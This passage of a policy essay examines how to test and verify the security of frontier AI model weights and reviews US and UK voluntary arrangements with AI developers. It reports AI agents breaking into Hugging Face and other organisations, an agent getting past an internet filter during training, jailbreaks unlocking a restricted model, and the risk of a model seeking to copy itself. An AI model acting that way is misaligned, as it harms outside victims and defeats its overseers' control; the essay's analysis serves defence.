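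Giving testers a foothold solves much of this problem. An agency can ask the developer to assume that an attacker already controls a certain server, without explaining how. The choice of server is a clue, but the agency can hide it by also testing from nine servers picked at random.

The advantage of in-house testing is that the company's engineers know about its undocumented servers, understand the tools that researchers use to load and change the weights, and can test every day. But people who built a system tend to share its designers' assumptions, and an in-house team may find it hard to tell the chief executive that a product launch is unsafe.

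Because a test report could also help thieves, Banerjee and Aarne want the government to classify the results and share only anonymous lessons with other developers. But as with classified briefings, the engineers who need the findings might not have clearance to read them. Government systems can also be breached, as in the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers tampered with a supplier's software and affected both the Pentagon and CISA. It may be safest to keep the detailed report in a secure room at the company, where officials can read it.

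### Why a failed break-in proves little

Suppose that testers try to steal the weights n times and fail every time. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, and that each has the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before such a run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The answer is the 95% upper bound:

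upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts | Highest chance of success still consistent with the results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After three failed attempts, the developer can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that each attempt had a 63% chance of success. After ten failures, that upper bound falls to 26%. But a state can try again, and with a 26% chance per attempt, it would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. To show by trial alone that an attempt has less than a 5% chance of success, a developer would need 59 failures in a row, which would take until the 2080s at one large test a year.

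Real tests give even less assurance, because the attempts are not independent. The same team tends to use the same tools and habits each time, under the same contract restrictions. If the only workable route runs through a maintenance contractor whom the testers may not approach, all ten attempts fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, ten failed attempts give no more assurance than one, for which the bound is 95%. The system also changes between attempts, so an old failure may concern servers that no longer exist.

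Another limit is that the formula bounds the testers' chance of success, while the developer wants to know the state's. More attempts would not remove this limit, because even a thousand failures by people without a state's skills would show only that people like them usually fail.

A successful break-in is more informative than a failed one because it proves that at least one route exists. How much it proves depends on the access the testers were given at the start. If they began with an administrator's password, the developer learns what would happen after a state stole one, but not how likely that theft is.

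Testers can learn more from a few attempts by attacking each barrier separately. Suppose a thief must get into the office network, then reach the servers that hold the weights, and then copy the weights out unnoticed. Testers make ten attempts at each, starting each time from where the previous barrier ends, and succeed five times, four times and once. The rough chance of getting through all three is:

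0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%

Showing directly that the chance was below 2% would have taken 149 complete attempts with no successes. But the estimate is shaky, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%, which would raise the total to about 8%. Multiplying the rates also assumes that getting past one barrier does not help with the next, yet a bribed administrator might let an attacker past all three. The main benefit is that the developer learns which barrier is weakest.

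### Evidence other than a trial attack

An assessor can read a system's design, list every path by which the weights could leave, and work out what would have to fail for each to open. This works best when the design has few paths. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built data centres for running models, with strictly separated compartments, links that carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between compartments do what they should. Such a proof covers all cases within the design as written, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it does not cover construction errors such as a wrongly connected cable.

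An assessor can check some defences more easily than an attacker's skill. If hardware caps how much data can leave, the assessor can measure the cap and calculate how long a theft would take. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes another defence, which is to check the model's answers for signs that someone has hidden weights in them. It aims to make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The assessor can test either defence with a dummy file as large as the real weights, so the test does not put the model at risk.

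To check who can reach the weights, an assessor compares the developer's list with the access the systems actually allow. A developer might report 300 people, and the assessor might also find 40 administrators at the cloud company, some automated programs and a backup that nobody had counted. The check also needs to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *AI Security Priorities* recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, because otherwise it may have all the access of the employee who started it.

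A review of insider risk can examine how vulnerable employees are to coercion, which trial attacks mostly can't test because testers may not blackmail employees or threaten their families. The draft SL5 standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Employees at every level fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. For the top two levels, it also interviews the employees and their referees. The draft acknowledges that a private company can use only lawfully available sources and may need the government's help. An agency such as NPSA, or the American body that runs background checks, could give help with screening that no testing firm can.

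Vetting can miss employees who would help a foreign service without knowing it. RAND notes that the service can pose as a start-up that pays for feedback on a product, or as campaigners for openness. The reviewer should therefore also ask what any one person could do alone. The draft standard requires two people to approve critical operations that involve the most sensitive models.

Hardware can also provide evidence of which software is running, through a technique called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program loads, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. The assessor checks the signature to confirm that a genuine chip produced it, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If an intruder had altered the program, the fingerprints would differ.

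Attestation is strong evidence that a computer is running an approved program, but that program may still contain a flaw. An attacker may also be able to combine several approved operations to get data out, and the draft standard finds that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. It also says that some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that manufacturers do not design these features to resist physical attack. According to *AI Security Priorities*, there is no common format for checking evidence from different makers' chips. An assessor who finds such a gap can't get it closed quickly, because securing hardware supply chains would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

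Government advisers could contribute to most of these reviews without revealing secret methods, and in less time than a long trial attack takes. The reviews can still miss mistakes that the documents don't mention, so they work best alongside trial attacks from several starting points.

### How AI hackers change the test

AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have fewer resources than states. A developer that passed a test against criminals in January may face criminals with better tools by June, so an assessor should give the result an expiry date and repeat the test when a much stronger model appears.

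Testers, like attackers, can use AI agents to try thousands of routes with little effort. This may only partly solve the problem of too few attempts. *AI Security Priorities* warns that agents with similar training data tend to share blind spots. It makes the point about agents that check each other's work, but it applies equally to agents that attack. A thousand attempts by copies of one model may amount to little more than one independent attempt, so testers should use models from several developers alongside people.

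The company may have the advantage over the government here, because it has its newest model before anyone else and can use it to attack its own defences before release. Government testers can do the same only if the developer gives them access, which is a practical reason to link the NSA's work on models with any test of the developers' security.

Using the newest model in this way is risky because a model searching for routes to the weights may be searching for a way to copy itself. The draft SL5 standard counts models that act against their developer as a kind of insider but does not yet include measures designed for them. Until it does, testers would be wise to run such a model on a replica of the network, with dummy weights and no connection to the real network.

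## Voluntary security arrangements between governments and AI companies

Since 2025 the American and British governments have made several voluntary arrangements with AI developers. Most let officials examine a developer's models, especially for their ability to hack. The AI Action Plan is the only American arrangement that promised developers help against thieves and disloyal staff.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | What the company gives | What the company gets | What it covers |
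|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CAISI (a standards body in the Commerce Department), DHS and the Defense Department | Cooperation | Promised help against hackers and insiders | The company's secrets |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The NSA rates models; several agencies design the scheme | Up to 30 days' early access | A ruling on its model, and a say in who gets early access | The models' hacking ability |
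| Framework, August 2026 | The White House, after talks with developers | Early access, on unpublished terms | Unpublished | The models' hacking ability |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | A part in setting standards | The models' behaviour |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Four senior officials | Early warning of incidents (planned) | A hearing on future policy | Incidents and policy |
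| UK testing agreements | The AI Security Institute | Access to models, often before release | Test results | The models' abilities and safeguards |

### The Action Plan's promise

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, commits the government to working with developers so that they can protect their inventions from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others" (quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*). The developers took on no duties in return. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government.

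The job went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, together with DHS and the Defense Department. Cybersecurity Dive doubted at the time that agencies undergoing deep staff cuts could carry out the plan, and noted that NIST was losing AI and cyber researchers.

CAISI started working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. In 2025 its testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for a customer. An attacker could have used them to take over the customer's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This work was useful for protecting OpenAI's customers, but the flaws would not have helped an attacker reach the model's weights.

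The plan also calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, replied that private developers need such protection too, because most could not withstand attacks by the most capable states. IST has an interest in the subject because it set up an industry task force to work towards RAND's SL5, but LawAI, a legal research group, also judged that developers were not equipped to protect their weights and algorithms.

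### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, lists protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" among its aims, but none of its later sections assigns an agency to help AI developers do that. Most of section 2 concerns the government's own networks and critical infrastructure. For instance, CISA has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Section 2 treats AI developers as suppliers to the government's security services rather than as clients.

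Section 3 deals with the models and works in four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

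The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still meet the terms. They are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January at the earliest.

Under the order, the government's access will be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These requirements are the only part of section 3 that protects the company's secrets, and they guard against leaks by the government. The order does not define "appropriate". It also does not specify whether access means sending questions to a model on the developer's servers or holding a copy of the weights, which could itself be stolen. Under section 5, the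 order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A careful developer would put its own terms in a contract, such as keeping the weights on its own machines and naming the officials who may use them.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That is narrower than ruling out compulsory licences for AI models, which is how people often describe the order. Section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department could already require licences for exports.

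The order also gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which AI developers and infrastructure operators coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House announced the group, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July, about two weeks late, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Verdict reports that it includes CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War as well as private companies. Developers contribute the flaws their models find. As a side effect, they may benefit when a supplier fixes a program that also runs on their servers.

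### The framework nobody published

The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme in section 3. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. The consultant Alex Goryachev quotes a White House official as saying that the government would not "broadcast" documents just because they were unclassified. Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones.

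Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", Tucker (2026) reported in the Defense One article *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a published list of hacking tasks would help a developer train its model to look weaker or stronger than it is. Keeping the terms of the arrangements secret is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell what "appropriate" protection the government has agreed to give a company's model, or whether a smaller developer would get the same terms as OpenAI.

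### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

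*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, appoints an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an independent auditor, and has a committee of its board oversee both. None of these layers addresses the theft of model weights by outsiders or employees, although controls that stop a model from getting into other systems might also stop it from copying itself out.

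In this respect the accord covers less than its predecessors. In the commitments President Biden negotiated in 2023, leading developers promised to invest in cyber security and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights, and 16 companies repeated the promise at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set of promises provided for an independent auditor to check that companies kept them. The accord does provide for an auditor, but not to check how companies secure their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Klyman, Bommasani and colleagues scored the companies on the 2023 promises, and most did badly on securing weights.

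Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although Anthropic relies on both for computing. An audit of Anthropic alone would therefore leave out some of the data centers where its models run.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks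 and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. Its members include the FBI, and its aims include preventing foreign states from misusing AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecution may deter thefts like Linwei Ding's, but it happens only after the files have been taken.

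The six companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce how it will introduce its controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards exist. If each company writes its own standards, its auditor can only check whether it follows rules it chose itself.

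### Britain's testing agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of DSIT, the department that publishes the Cyber security breaches survey. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so testing is voluntary. Developers let it test their models, often before release, and it shares its findings with them. The government has signed general cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

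In 2025 AISI's testers tried to get around the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses. As with CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, the testing did not cover whether a spy could steal the product.

Other parts of the government help protect model weights, mostly through general guidance. DSIT's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles and covers developers' assets and infrastructure. NPSA and NCSC may also advise large developers privately, but neither publishes a list of the companies it helps.

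### Export controls and the word "voluntary"

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, so the controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for all customers.

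The published reasons for the export controls on Anthropic's models concerned security, although the controls could look like punishment for refusing to let officials examine the models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, CNN, 2026) reported that Amazon had found a jailbreak that gave Fable, the version with extra safeguards, the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other public models had similar ones. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, cited national security risks.

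The government let some approved American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these "and future models", and to report malicious activity. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes the terms. Companies make similar promises in voluntary agreements, but Anthropic made these while its best products were off the market.

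In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". Under the order, the developer and the government choose the partners together, but a company is in a poor position to disagree about the list when a competitor has just lost its main products for more than two weeks.

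The scheme is voluntary in the sense that no law requires developers to join. But a developer that stays out still faces a government that can stop its sales on short notice, buys its products, and investigates it through the FTC. A clear licensing law might leave the company freer, because it would define the company's obligations and let it appeal.

The ban may also have made companies more cautious about reporting weaknesses. In June, a partner's report of a flaw soon led to the product being shut down, so the next company that finds a jailbreak or a gap in the protection of its weights has a reason to fix it quietly.

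### How late the incidents became public

By October the task force's leaders were warning developers that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated", although no federal law specifically required AI developers to report such incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter includes the question of whether there should be such a law, and the leaders had not yet decided that question.

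The table gives the dates of three incidents: the break-in at Hugging Face (as reported by OpenAI and Fortune), Anthropic's tests (Anadolu Agency), and the September case (Press Trust of India).

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
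| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests | From April 2026 | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September |

At least three months passed between Anthropic's earliest incident and the company's announcement. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The third case took five days at most, which may mean OpenAI had improved its monitoring, or only that this incident was easier to spot.

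A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. Under rules like Germany's, the 24 hours start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that notices nothing for months has nothing to report. A developer that is slow to notice its own agent breaking into another company might also be slow to notice an intruder copying files from its servers. Regularly testing whether its staff can detect an intruder would do more to speed up detection than a stricter deadline.

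### The case for advice and the case for legal duties

Vance and Clayton are the most prominent defenders of the voluntary approach. Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial markets regulator, expects oversight of AI to grow out of dialogue with the companies. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues in more detail that the companies know far more about AI safety than the government does, and that early access is valuable because it gives the government a head start. He compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe over decades as regulators and engineers learned from accidents.

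The comparison fits model safety better than the protection of model weights. Nobody knows how to certify that a model will behave well, but the security measures in RAND's SL1 and SL2 are well established, and a law could require them now. A law requiring SL5 today would call for protection that no company can buy.

Opponents of the voluntary approach include the Democratic representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer. Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or good publicity. A later president can cancel an executive order in a day. Ashdown and Buckley of RUSI make a stronger argument, based on competition. If a protective measure delayed each new model by a month, and a developer that adopted it alone lost $500 million of sales to its rival, neither would adopt it, even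 if both would accept the delay on equal terms. Advice cannot solve that problem, and an agreement between the two might break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Defenders of voluntary advice can reply that legal duties tend to produce paperwork, a complaint made by some holders of Cyber Essentials certificates, and that companies hide problems from anyone who can fine them. Supporters of legal duties can answer that in Britain the NCSC already advises companies while a separate body, the ICO, imposes fines, and that American developers could face penalties after June 2026 anyway.

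Some security requirements are already law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow their practices for securing unreleased weights. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, so they would probably not have to report a spy quietly copying a model. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the infrastructure they run on. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write many of the accord's principles into law, such as internal risk management and outside evaluation.

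Clayton has a middle course. He may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, FINRA, which can fine and expel them because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. Without a similar law, an AI developer could leave an organisation that fined it. Self-regulation would therefore still need a law from Congress, though a much shorter one than a full security code.
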